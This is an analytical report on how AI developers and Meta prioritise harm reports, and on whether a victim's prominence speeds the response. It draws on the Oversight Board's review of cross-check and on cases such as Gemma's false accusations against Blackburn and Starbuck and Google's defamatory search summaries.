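# Whose AI harm reports are handled first: prominence, unequal protection and fair triage

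## How AI developers handle harm reports, and how prominence can affect it

A *harm report* is a message to an AI developer from someone its system has hurt, or from someone who expects the system to hurt a person soon. Developers receive more of these reports than they can examine at once, so they have to decide which to handle first, a process called *triage*. Social media platforms faced the same shortage of reviewers years earlier, and some of them gave well-known people special treatment. Whether AI developers do the same depends on how a report moves through the company and who can speed it up.

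Worldwide counts of harm reports are not public, but related figures suggest the workload. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, received 398,000 appeals from banned users in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. That figure covers only one group of complainants at one company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has said that "a small team" reviews chats in which users seem to be planning violence, in a passage Al-Sibai quoted in the magazine Futurism.

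*Severity* is how bad the harm is for each person affected, including how hard it is to undo. *Prominence* is how well known or powerful the affected person is. *Salience* is how much attention a case gets from the press, the public, officials or the company's own leaders, regardless of its severity. A famous victim tends to make a case salient, though a lawsuit or a viral post can do the same for an unknown person's case. If a chatbot gives an actor the wrong birthplace and the actor jokes about it to millions of followers, the case is salient but the harm is close to nil. A nurse whose former partner uses an image generator to make a convincing nude picture of her and sends it to her colleagues may live with the consequences for years, even if no journalist or executive ever hears about it.

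An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. One incident may produce thousands of reports or none. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD's definition, however, requires actual harm, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The difference affects triage because a fast response often does the most good when a report warns of harm that has not yet happened. Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If staff count every recurrence separately, the same complaint from ten thousand people looks like ten thousand small cases, and staff can rank each of them below one case on the evening news.

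### One report, five steps

The nurse's report has to pass through five steps: the developer receives it, checks it, ranks it against others, acts on it, and later audits how it handled the case. An actor's report about the same kind of circulating picture would go through the same steps, but with different chances of getting through each one.

Users may struggle to find where to report harm from an AI product. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that feedback menus always offered categories for poor output but only sometimes for harm, bias or offensive content, and that some products kept their "Report" option on a separate path that users might not think to look for. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many AI researchers did not know the channels existed. Developers have good reason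 to look beyond their own software, since people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues. The actor can bypass the usual reporting channels because a publicist can ring the company or a newspaper. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories track serious incidents partly by monitoring media reports (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025), but this finds only incidents that the press has covered.

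To check a report, the developer must establish that the harm is real and that its system had a part in it. In *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Anthropic asks people who report safety issues for "enough detail for us to replicate the issue". This is reasonable to ask of a researcher but hard for the nurse to provide, because she did not type the prompt and may not know which product her former partner used. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the location, yet most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. Prominence shortens this step even if nobody at the company intends to favour anyone, because the actor's lawyers can pay someone to find these details and a reviewer will recognise the actor's face without proof of identity.

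The best-documented effect of prominence is on how developers rank reports. Organisations that receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that, when prioritising, it is critical to know whether the reporter has gone public or is about to. They have good reason, because once a trick for getting past a safeguard is public, strangers can copy it and more people are likely to be harmed. But publicity also embarrasses the company, and a rule that moves public cases up the queue would respond to both the danger and the embarrassment. A developer that cares about the danger would give the same priority to an easily copied trick that has spread through private groups.

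A developer can respond to a harm report with a *single fix*, which stops one reported output or protects one person, or a *general fix*, which stops the same failure for everyone. If the company responds to the actor's complaint by blocking prompts that contain the actor's name, the nurse gains nothing. If it stops its model from undressing any real person, she is protected too, perhaps sooner than her own report would have achieved. This is a reason to handle prominent cases first, but only when they lead to general fixes.

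An audit checks past decisions to see whether they were right and whether similar cases were treated alike. Prominent people's reports get a similar review without an audit, because their lawyers write again and reporters call to find out what happened. The nurse's report stays closed unless someone at the company reads a sample of closed reports. If auditors look only at disputed decisions, they will mainly find mistakes that affected people with the means to dispute them.

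### Protection from enforcement and protection from harm

Prominent people can receive two kinds of special treatment, which discussions tend to conflate. *Protection from enforcement* benefits those who have broken the rules, as when a company leaves their post up or sends it for another review before removing it. *Protection from harm* benefits those whom someone else has wronged, as when a company takes down a fake image of them sooner or assigns more senior staff to their case. Most of what the public knows about special treatment on platforms concerns protection from enforcement, especially cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review before it removes content from listed accounts.

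That evidence does not by itself show that famous victims get faster help. A company may hesitate to punish a head of state because a wrongful removal would have serious consequences, yet handle that person's complaints in the ordinary queue. It may also do the reverse. Different teams often make the two kinds of decision and worry about different errors. Showing that famous victims are better protected from harm would require comparing how long well-known and unknown victims waited, and what fix each got, for reports of similar severity and proof.

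The two privileges interact in one situation, when a prominent person posts an abusive image of an unknown person. Each hour of extra review for the poster exposes the victim for another hour. A comparison of famous and unknown victims would miss this delay because it results from the poster's prominence.

### How AI developers differ from platforms

Other users usually see harm on a social network and can report it, but much of the harm that chatbots do happens in private conversations, where the only person present is the one being hurt, who may be a child or may be considering suicide. Such cases often become known late, through a lawsuit or a police investigation. However, developers can scan chats for problems that nobody has reported. Software that scans the text of a conversation doesn't factor in fame unless someone designs it to, so wider detection could offset some of the advantage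 that well-connected people have in getting a report through.

The harmful output also comes from the developer's own system. If a chatbot encourages self-harm, its developer has a defective product and cannot say that a user wrote the output, as a platform can with a post. The report may also become evidence in court, which may affect who handles it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that OpenAI told the nonprofit its incident response draws on research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. Each has a legitimate task in a serious incident. But legal and communications staff are responsible for dealing with lawsuits and publicity, so if they help decide what counts as urgent, a report's prominence can directly affect its priority. OpenAI has not published how much influence they have over these decisions.

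A developer can protect every user of a model by changing it, whereas a platform that removes copies of a banned picture must make a new decision about the next picture. OpenAI changed its model in this way in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the chatbot too flattering. Alibaba Cloud told the Future of Life Institute that it can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Changing a model does not remove images already on other people's phones or fix rival products with the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may share a flaw.

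Some companies run both social platforms and AI models. Meta has Facebook, Instagram and its own AI models, Google has YouTube and Gemini, and xAI's chatbot Grok operates inside the social network X. The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, including the spread of manipulated sexual images. A fix in one service can leave the problem in another. In January 2026 the company announced measures to keep the Grok account on X from putting real people into revealing clothing, but later investigations found that the separate Grok app still made such images, as the Future of Life Institute records. Companies like these could plausibly also bring good and bad habits from platform moderation to their handling of AI harm, but so far this is only an inference from their ownership of both kinds of service.

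### What developers publish about their triage

None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI appears to have published the order in which its staff handle reports from people its systems have harmed.

OpenAI has published the most about how it handles reports. In *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, it says it aims to review user reports "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline. It weighs factors such as legal requirements, the severity of the violation and repeat offences, but it uses them to decide what happens to the offender, not which report to review first. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, software and trained staff review the reports. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes sorting in more detail. Reviewers of flagged chats can escalate a case, dismiss it or give it lower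 priority, and cases that may involve serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria", which OpenAI does not list. This process begins with software that flags possibly dangerous users, so it shows that OpenAI ranks by risk in one area but not how it handles a report from a victim.

OpenAI publishes median handling times in spreadsheets for the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires transparency reports. The accompanying *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that, for a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by volume. A subcategory with three notices therefore counts as much as one with three thousand. Medians also hide the longest waits, where neglect would show. OpenAI's duties under the Act are about to grow. The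 Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the company has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Its researchers opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and collected harmful answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In September 2025 they sent the 20 worst through OpenAI's European reporting form. Two weeks later they had received one reply, with no indication of which report it answered. OpenAI may have read the other 19 without replying. The group sent no matching reports in the name of someone famous, so the result is evidence of poor response to an ordinary user but can't show whether prominent people are treated better.

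Anthropic accepts harm reports through an email address, a report button on shared chats and web forms, but has no deadline for handling them or rule for ranking them. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, roughly one in ten of the appeals it received. These figures cover people whom the company accused of breaking its rules. It gives no comparable figures for people who reported harm, and does not break down the appeals by prominence. Anthropic has also published a compliance framework under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, but it addresses catastrophic risks, and the nurse's case falls far below its thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident.

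Google, Meta and xAI disclose less. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found no mention of a reporting channel in those of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. They did not examine every help page, and Google does accept reports of security attacks on its AI through a reward programme and sends complaints about content elsewhere. A developer can also have a reporting channel without having an order of priority for the reports. Microsoft comes closer to a stated duty by requiring its product teams to have repeatable processes for collecting user feedback and triaging problems that appear after release.

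## Meta's special review for prominent accounts

Cross-check is an extra review that Meta gives certain posts before removing them. It begins only after the company's software or staff have judged that a post breaks the rules. Most of the public detail comes from the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022. Meta created the Board to review its content decisions, but the Board's recommendations do not bind the company.

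### How the programme came to light

Meta began the programme in 2013. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, staff compiled lists of accounts whose posts they considered especially risky to remove by mistake, and most employees could add to them until September 2020. By 16 October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users, pages, groups and other entities.

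The Oversight Board learned of cross-check in 2021, while deciding whether Meta had been right to suspend Donald Trump's accounts. Meta had not mentioned the programme in its submission and described it only when the Board asked whether Trump's account had received different treatment. In its decision that May, the Board asked Meta to explain cross-check and to report how its error rate compared with that of ordinary moderation.

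In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee. Some Meta staff had called the practice of exempting users "not publicly defensible". The Journal also reported that users in the programme had 24 hours to edit or delete a post that broke the rules before facing a penalty. The Oversight Board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming, and Meta then asked it to review the programme.

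Even during that review, Meta fully answered only 58 of the Board's 74 questions. It also withheld the names on the list, arguing that disclosing them would breach its privacy obligations. The Board could therefore reconstruct the procedure in detail but not check who benefited from it.

### The list-based track

At the time of the review, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, such as removing a post or covering it with a warning screen. Even at 99% accuracy, the Board pointed out, that would mean a million mistakes daily. For most users, Meta acted as soon as its software or a reviewer found a violation. For accounts on the list, it waited for more people to look. Meta called this track Early Response Secondary Review, and a post on it could go through five reviews:

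1. Software or a human reviewer finds that the post breaks a rule.
2. A regional team of employees and contractors, who know the local language and context, reviews the post.
3. If the regional team agrees, the Early Response Team, which has more expertise in Meta's policies, reviews it. This is the first team that can order its removal.
4. In difficult or risky cases, the Early Response Team consults policy specialists and the public policy, communications and legal teams.
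5. In rare cases, Meta's senior leaders decide.

The post stayed visible during the review, and other users could share it. If reviewers at any stage found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up, so it could be removed only if every stage found a violation.

To illustrate the effect of that rule, suppose that each review is wrong one time in ten and that the mistakes are independent. If a flagged post goes through two further reviews, Meta will wrongly remove a harmless post 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and leave up one that breaks the rules 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). With four further reviews, the figures are 0.01% and 34%. These error rates are invented, but at any rates the rule reduces mistaken removals by leaving up more posts that should come down. Meta accepted this trade, telling the Board that it generally considered preventing mistaken removals more important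 than limiting views of posts that broke the rules, because of "the perception of censorship".

Listed users also had better access to exceptions. Meta lets only specialised teams apply some of its rules, including the allowance for leaving up newsworthy posts that violate its policies. About 0.01% of the content Meta identified for enforcement reached such reviewers through cross-check. A listed user's post always reached them before Meta could remove it. The Board therefore called it misleading for Meta to say that the same policies applied to everyone. However, the specialists did not necessarily know the post's language and relied on translations and notes from the regional team.

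Meta's target for review by the regional team alone was 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the possible violation. From March 2021 to February 2022, the mean time to a final decision was more than five days. It was about 12 days for users in the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria, and the longest wait was 222 days. The overall mean was probably well above five days, since the United States and Canada together supplied 42% of the posts on this track. Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views soon after it goes up, so removing it after 12 days does little for anyone it has hurt.

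Meta said that it dealt with the most harmful violations first, for example by putting hate speech ahead of spam. The case of the Brazilian footballer Neymar suggests that this ranking did not work reliably. He posted non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude images shared without the consent of the person shown) on Facebook and Instagram. The post stayed up for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and an internal review found that people had viewed it 56 million times. The delay was short by the standards of cross-check, but it was long enough for an account with over 100 million followers to spread the images far beyond Meta's ability to recall them. The Board found it hard to see how such a post could have waited at all if Meta had been ranking by severity.

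Meta told the Board that it would normally have disabled Neymar's account but had only removed the post. Meta later announced a deal for him to stream games exclusively on Facebook. The Board noted the deal but did not show that it had influenced the decision. The Board also could not find out how often listed users avoided penalties, because Meta said it had no statistically significant data comparing them with other users.

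### The content-based track and the exemptions

In 2021 Meta added a second track, General Secondary Review, which by early 2022 covered posts by all users. The Board understood it to be partly a response to criticism of the lists. When software or a reviewer found a violation, a program called the cross-check ranker scored the post on five factors:

- how sensitive or topical its subject was
- how severe the penalty would be
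- how likely it was that the finding was wrong
- how many people the post would probably reach
- how sensitive the account was, which depended largely on the lists

If the score was high enough, Meta held off the penalty and queued the post for human review. The factors mostly estimated how serious it would be to remove a post wrongly. None directly measured how badly the post could hurt someone if it stayed up, although a wide reach makes both mistakes worse. The sensitivity of the subject and of the account carried the most weight, so prominence still counted for a lot on the track that was supposed to be open to everyone.

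The regional teams had to review posts from listed accounts first and gave the content-based queue whatever time remained. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty without a second review. Meta's *overturn rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that a second review reverses, was about 80% for the content-based queue in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May. The ranker selected likely mistakes, so these rates are weak evidence about Meta's other decisions. But they suggest that Meta was removing many legitimate posts without a second review after its own software had marked them as doubtful.

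The overturn rate on the list-based track varied between 30% and 90% over a year. When it was lowest, about 70% of the listed users' posts under review did break the rules, and they stayed visible while staff confirmed it. An unlisted user could lose a post that had a 70% or 80% chance of being legitimate because no reviewer was free. If Meta had assigned reviewers where they were most likely to correct a mistake, it would often have given the unlisted user priority.

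Meta described the overturn rate as the "efficacy rate" of cross-check. But the rate measures how often later reviewers disagree with the first decision, regardless of who is right. Reviewers afraid of offending a celebrity would clear more posts, which would raise the rate. Meta would have had to check whether the final decisions were correct to distinguish caution from accuracy, and it gave the Board no evidence that it did.

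A third arrangement exempted certain accounts from enforcement of particular rules. Meta called these exemptions "technical corrections", while press reports called them whitelisting. Before a post entered either track of cross-check, software checked whether the account was exempt from the rule at issue. If it was, Meta took no action under that rule and nobody reviewed the post. This happened about a thousand times a day.

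Meta said that the exemptions mainly concerned spam and impersonation. For example, software can wrongly flag a reputable publisher as a spammer because it posts very often. Exemptions are sensible in such cases, and narrow ones do little harm to other users. But Meta admitted that different teams had in the past given the same account different exemptions, which together shielded it from a wide range of rules. This could happen without anyone deciding to put the account above the rules. In September 2022 Meta told the Board that four technical corrections were still active.

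### How Meta decided whose posts mattered

Meta tagged each account on the list by type and sensitivity. The categories included government and civic figures, media organisations, businesses and creators, people involved in major events, accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake, and accounts that posed a legal risk. Meta decided who qualified using factors such as advertising spending and how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake.

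*Escalation* means passing a case to people with more authority or expertise. Meta's tag for "extremely high severity" corresponded to a risk of "escalation at the highest levels (CEO, COO)". The scale largely measured how much trouble a mistake would cause Meta. A large advertiser whose post was wrongly deleted could ring an executive, but if Meta deleted a local reporter's only video of a massacre, the public might lose important evidence without anyone senior at the company hearing of it.

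The selection process favoured people Meta already knew. A dedicated team made sure eligible government officials were on the list, and businesses could qualify by reaching a set level of spending or revenue. Meta had no comprehensive system for journalists, human rights defenders and civil society figures, and individual employees with local knowledge decided whom to include. An employee could add an account without anyone else reviewing the choice.

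The United States and Canada were also overrepresented. At the time of the Board's briefing, they had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the entities on the list and 42% of the posts reviewed. Meta's revenue per person there was about three times as high as in Europe and 12 times as high as in the Asia-Pacific region. These figures do not prove that revenue determined who was on the list, since American users may post more or Meta may know more about them. But the Board found no sign that the distribution followed the risk to human rights, which is greater in many countries where Meta earns less.

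Specialised teams at Meta handled government requests and could remove a post immediately, even if it came from a listed account. So the long wait in list-based review was a choice about whose interests justified an exception, and the person shown in an intimate image had no comparable way to avoid the wait.

### Meta's defence and the Board's reply

Meta argued that moderation on this scale inevitably removes many posts that break no rule, and that some of these mistakes do much more damage than others. It gave the example of journalists in conflict zones, whose reports on armed groups can be mistaken for support of those groups. Posts that share racist abuse to condemn it can be removed under the hate speech rules, and photographs taken after breast surgery can be removed under the nudity rules. When asked what would go wrong without the list-based track, Meta's officials said that mistaken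 removals could impede communication during a natural disaster or political upheaval.

Meta said openly that cross-check helped it manage relations with business partners. It also said that wrongly removing content from a popular page affected the page's followers. The second reason has some merit, since deleting a health ministry's flood warning harms far more people than deleting the same words from an account with twenty followers.

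The overturn rates give the defence some support. Even in the period with the lowest rate, reviewers decided that about three in ten of the listed users' flagged posts were within the rules. Immediate removal would have taken all of those posts down. The slow reviews also did little damage to legitimate posts, which stayed visible in the meantime. For example, a ministry's flood warning could stay up even if Meta's staff took a week to approve it.

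The Board accepted that extra review could protect important speech. It thought a list should include journalists, public officials, candidates and human rights defenders, and that a large following could be evidence of public interest but did not justify a place on its own. It objected that Meta ran the programme largely for people other than those it cited in defending it. Meta had recognised its mistaken removals of an Indigenous artist's work, a news report about the Taliban and a post about breast cancer symptoms only after the Board took up the cases.

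The Board could not count how many journalists or dissidents were missing from the list because Meta withheld the names. It based its criticism instead on how Meta chose the accounts, what the tags measured and where the listed users lived. This is strong evidence of Meta's priorities but weaker evidence of how many deserving people it left out. The Board concluded that cross-check was designed more directly to satisfy business concerns than to protect vulnerable voices, and that it did not meet the human rights responsibilities Meta had accepted.

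### What the Board recommended and what Meta changed

The Board made 32 recommendations. In early 2023, Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, said it would assess one, and refused five. Several of the recommendations concern problems that anyone who ranks urgent cases will face.

The Board recommended that Meta hide or remove a post during review if the first assessment found a severe violation. Of the Board's recommendations, this one would have helped Neymar's victim most. Users would see a notice in the post's place, and the post could return if reviewers cleared it. For less serious violations, Meta could slow the post's spread instead. This would keep most of the protection against mistaken removal without making victims bear the harm of the delay. Meta accepted the recommendation and said that it already removed some "extremely high severity" content while review was pending. It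 did not say which content, and the Board had found that posts from listed accounts stayed up until the necessary reviews were complete.

The Board also wanted separate workflows for speech that matters to human rights and for Meta's business partners, because in a shared queue a dissident competes with an advertiser for the same reviewers. Staff handling the human rights cases would not report to the teams that deal with governments or look after important customers. Meta agreed in part, but said the line between business and human rights was not always easy to draw and that its public policy team would remain one of several that reviewers consult. By the end of 2025, Meta had moved separate workflows back to "assessing feasibility".

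The Oversight Board told Meta to hire enough reviewers for the posts it selected and to stop running a backlog. It ruled out raising the ranker's threshold so that fewer posts qualified, which would shorten the queue but leave the doubtful decisions unchecked. The Board also asked Meta to consider reserving some of its specialists' time for unlisted users, so that those users did not depend on whatever time was left over. Meta committed to clearing the backlog, and the Board has since reported that Meta did so for posts from listed users and cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half.

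Meta resisted most where the Board asked for openness. It publishes the categories of people it lists but not the detailed criteria, because it fears that people would manipulate the criteria. It refused to mark listed accounts publicly or to let people apply to be listed, and said that a public mark would attract attackers. That is a serious concern for dissidents, but the Board had already proposed that human rights defenders and others at risk stay unmarked unless they chose otherwise. The argument is weaker for a head of state or a film star, since many users already assume that such accounts get special treatment.

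Meta also refused to tell people who report a listed user's post that special procedures apply and may delay the decision. Someone who reports an intimate image of herself therefore cannot tell whether Meta has rejected her report, lost it or sent it through several more reviews. She may wait for an answer when she would do better to call a lawyer or the police.

Meta has moved slowly on its promises to publish error rates and delays. In 2023 it refused to report how many views harmful posts collect during extra review, but agreed to work towards an annual report on cross-check. By the end of 2025 its data systems could produce the main figures, but it was still validating them before deciding how to share them. An internal dashboard tracked overturn rates. Meta's priority for 2026 was to measure more accurately how long violating posts spend at each stage of review, more than three years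 after the Board drew attention to those delays. In its progress report for the second half of 2024, Meta said it would not disclose how many accounts it adds to the lists.

The detailed appendix to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), written for Meta, supports the judgement that Meta had improved how it managed its cross-check lists but left the central choices in place. That is more modest than the report's description of the Board as "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". The list-based track continues as Sensitive Entity Secondary Review, a name Meta adopted in April 2024. Software now identifies some listed accounts that often break the rules, and staff consider whether to remove them from the programme. Meta had also begun to check whether everyone in its government and civic category belonged there, and gave the job to specialists outside the teams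 that usually choose those accounts.

Dynamic Multi Review, a different system, may bring a larger change. It sends a decision back to more reviewers and follows the majority. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how widely a post is spreading and how much harm it could do. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 for ways to cover more users, and then invested further in this system.

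Majority voting avoids the lopsided errors of the list-based track. If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, whether or not the post breaks the rules. The real improvement is probably smaller, because reviewers who share the same training or the same misleading translation will often make the same mistake. Majority voting can still correct a wrongful removal without making it as easy for a harmful post to survive as the list-based track does. Meta's description of how it sets the number of reviews does not mention the poster's prominence.

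Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% on a weekly basis since it began trying to reduce them. It did not say how much of this came from extra reviews. It had also started to concentrate on severe violations, and removing fewer posts means fewer wrongful removals. Meta attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to changes made to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to limit that content. It did not give separate figures for listed and unlisted users, so the report does not show whether the gap between them has narrowed.

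### Prominent posters and prominent victims

Cross-check is a weaker precedent for AI harm reports than it first appears, because it gave prominent people more careful review of their own posts. That review was often slow, which benefited the poster because the post stayed up, whereas delay adds to the harm for a victim who wants a fake image taken down. We therefore can't use the average wait of 12 days for American users on the Cross-check list to estimate how long famous Americans wait when they report abuse.

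The Board was studying a system for preventing mistaken removals, and Meta did not tell it how quickly staff handled complaints by listed users. Neymar's case does not show whether Meta would have acted within minutes if a stranger had posted intimate images of him, though that is quite possible.

A company handling AI harm reports can also come to rank cases by the trouble it expects from them. This could happen at Meta without anyone believing that celebrities deserved better treatment. Staff who wrongly removed a famous person's post were likely to hear about it from an executive, but they usually heard nothing if the post belonged to an unknown person. Staff who learn from such complaints will come to see famous people's cases as riskier. They will be right about the risk to the company, but may not notice that they have stopped assessing the risk to anyone else.

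Delay favoured Neymar at Meta, but at an AI developer the same incentive would favour a quick response to a well-known victim, who can also go straight to the company's leadership. This is a reasonable prediction from Meta's experience, but it needs evidence from the developers themselves.

A developer's written definitions can show whether its triage has the same weakness. A scale that reserves the highest priority for cases where a person faces death, serious injury or lasting abuse at least measures harm. The company has repeated Meta's mistake if the highest priority means that the chief executive may have to get involved, even if it calls the scale "severity". Staffing matters too, because a developer with no list of important people may still promise a prompt human response to complaints that arrive through its lawyers or business partners, while reports from the public get whatever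 time is left.

A closer parallel to cross-check is how developers treat customers who misuse their systems. A developer might hesitate to suspend a large business customer whose software produces abusive images, and ask several teams to confirm the violation while the software keeps running. Like Meta's listed users, the customer would benefit from each extra day of review, while the people in the images would be harmed.

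## Whom AI developers have helped first

On 31 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, published a letter to Google's chief executive about false accusations of sexual misconduct that the company's Gemma model had produced about her. Google announced the same day that it would remove Gemma from the website where people had been asking it questions, according to VentureBeat. Other people who complained about false statements from Google's AI waited months, and some of them were also well known.

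### A senator and an activist

Gemma is a family of models that developers can download and build into their products. In 2025 people could also try it in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. When someone asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma described an accusation that nobody had made and linked to news articles that did not exist.

Google said that non-developers had been using Gemma in AI Studio to ask factual questions, and that it was withdrawing the model from AI Studio "to prevent this confusion". Fortune (2025) reported that Google had never meant Gemma for consumers or for factual questions. That may be true, but it does not explain the timing, because Google already faced a lawsuit over the model.

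Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, filed the lawsuit on 22 October. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Starbuck, 2025) lists 22 false statements that he says Google's AI produced about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Most came from Gemma, and they included invented accusations of sexual assault and of raping a child.

Starbuck first complained in December 2023, when he posted on X that Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, had linked him to a white supremacist, and tagged Google's chief executive. By his account, a Google employee contacted him that day and he emailed her the details. He complained publicly again on 22 February 2024, and a senior director working on Bard began following him on X. Two days later, the employee he had emailed wrote that she had tried to help but failed, and that she had resigned. His lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025.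 If this account is right, Starbuck's prominence got him a personal contact at Google within hours but did not get the problem solved.

These are allegations, which the judge accepted only to decide whether to dismiss the case. Her ruling, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), let it proceed. She had not seen the lawyers' letters and did not know which statements, if any, they identified. She also found it unclear what Google's products had been showing users about Starbuck between February 2024 and July 2025.

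The earliest public warning that clearly covers Gemma's statements is the lawsuit, filed nine days before Google acted. The warnings of 2023 and early 2024 were about Bard, and the lawyers' letters predate 14 August, the date of the first Gemma statement in the complaint. These dates do not show that Google took one day to help a senator and nearly two years to help an activist. Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio also helped Starbuck, since it stopped everyone from questioning the model there.

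Google's answer to Starbuck is also incomplete. A company spokesperson said that most of his allegations concerned Bard errors that Google had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. But all 22 statements for which he is suing date from 2025.

Before writing her letter, Blackburn had also questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about false child abuse allegations that Gemma had produced about Starbuck and herself. By 31 October, Google had faced a lawsuit, questions in the Senate and a letter. Google may have acted because of Blackburn's office or because complaints were accumulating, but an ordinary complainant cannot question a company's representative at a Senate hearing.

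Google acted quickly for Senator Marsha Blackburn, but mostly by closing one route to the faulty model. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, and Google could not recall the copies they had downloaded. In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), which her office published three weeks later, she complained that Google had called errors like Gemma's unavoidable and the withdrawal a sufficient response. She pointed out that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question.

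### False claims in Google's search results

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. Around 2 September 2024, staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, found that Google was telling people in these summaries that the state's attorney general had sued the firm for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River Electric (2025) explained in its court complaint that the attorney general had sued other solar companies. Two of the sources Google cited were about that lawsuit, and neither mentioned Wolf River.

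Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success and then sued in March 2025. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a republished New York Times story, reports that Google said it had "acted quickly" once it learned of the error. But a search for the firm's name and the word "complaint" still brought up the false claim in November 2025, eight months after the lawsuit and 14 months after staff had noticed the problem. The firm said it had lost $388,000 in cancelled contracts, and its chief executive feared it could go out of business.

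Both accounts could be accurate. The complaint reproduces false answers to several differently worded searches, and their details differ. One dated the imaginary lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. Wolf River needed a general fix, but Google may have corrected only the answers it knew about while its software went on producing similar ones for other searches.

James Keene, an author and television producer whose life inspired the series *Black Bird*, has apparently waited longer. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google's summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. His lawsuit was in federal court by 22 September 2025. He says that false statements kept appearing until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about the problem. Google had not responded to the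 amended complaint when Bot Mutiny published its report, and no court has tested his account.

In Germany, Google's summaries falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The publishers sent Google a formal demand to stop in early 2026, but Google did not correct the information, according to ASIS International. They then won a ruling that Google is legally responsible for such claims. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

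OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) records that a Google AI summary falsely identified the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender and that he lost a concert because of it. It does not give the date he told Google or the date of any correction, so Google's response time cannot be calculated.

Wolf River and the German publishers are not famous, but they are not typical of unknown victims. Wolf River is the largest solar contractor in its state and has its own general counsel. The nurse whose former partner made a fake nude picture of her would have no such resources, and a report like hers would probably leave no public trace if the developer ignored it.

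### Fake images and videos

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, told the company in early December 2023 that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image tool Designer. He also contacted OpenAI. In mid-December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and he later said Microsoft's legal department had told him to delete the letter. In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members used Designer, and Microsoft tightened the tool's safeguards within days.

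About eight weeks passed between Jones's first report and those changes. Microsoft and OpenAI said that the technique he reported did not get past their safety systems, so acting on his warning might not have prevented the Swift images. However, he had warned of the general danger before there was a famous victim, and the visible changes came afterward. Swift's fame did not protect her from the first wave of abuse. One post stayed on X for about 17 hours and received tens of millions of views.

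OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Living people were supposed to appear in videos only if they had agreed, but this rule did not cover historical figures. Users made mocking videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and in early October his daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him at the estate's request. OpenAI said that there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likenesses are used.

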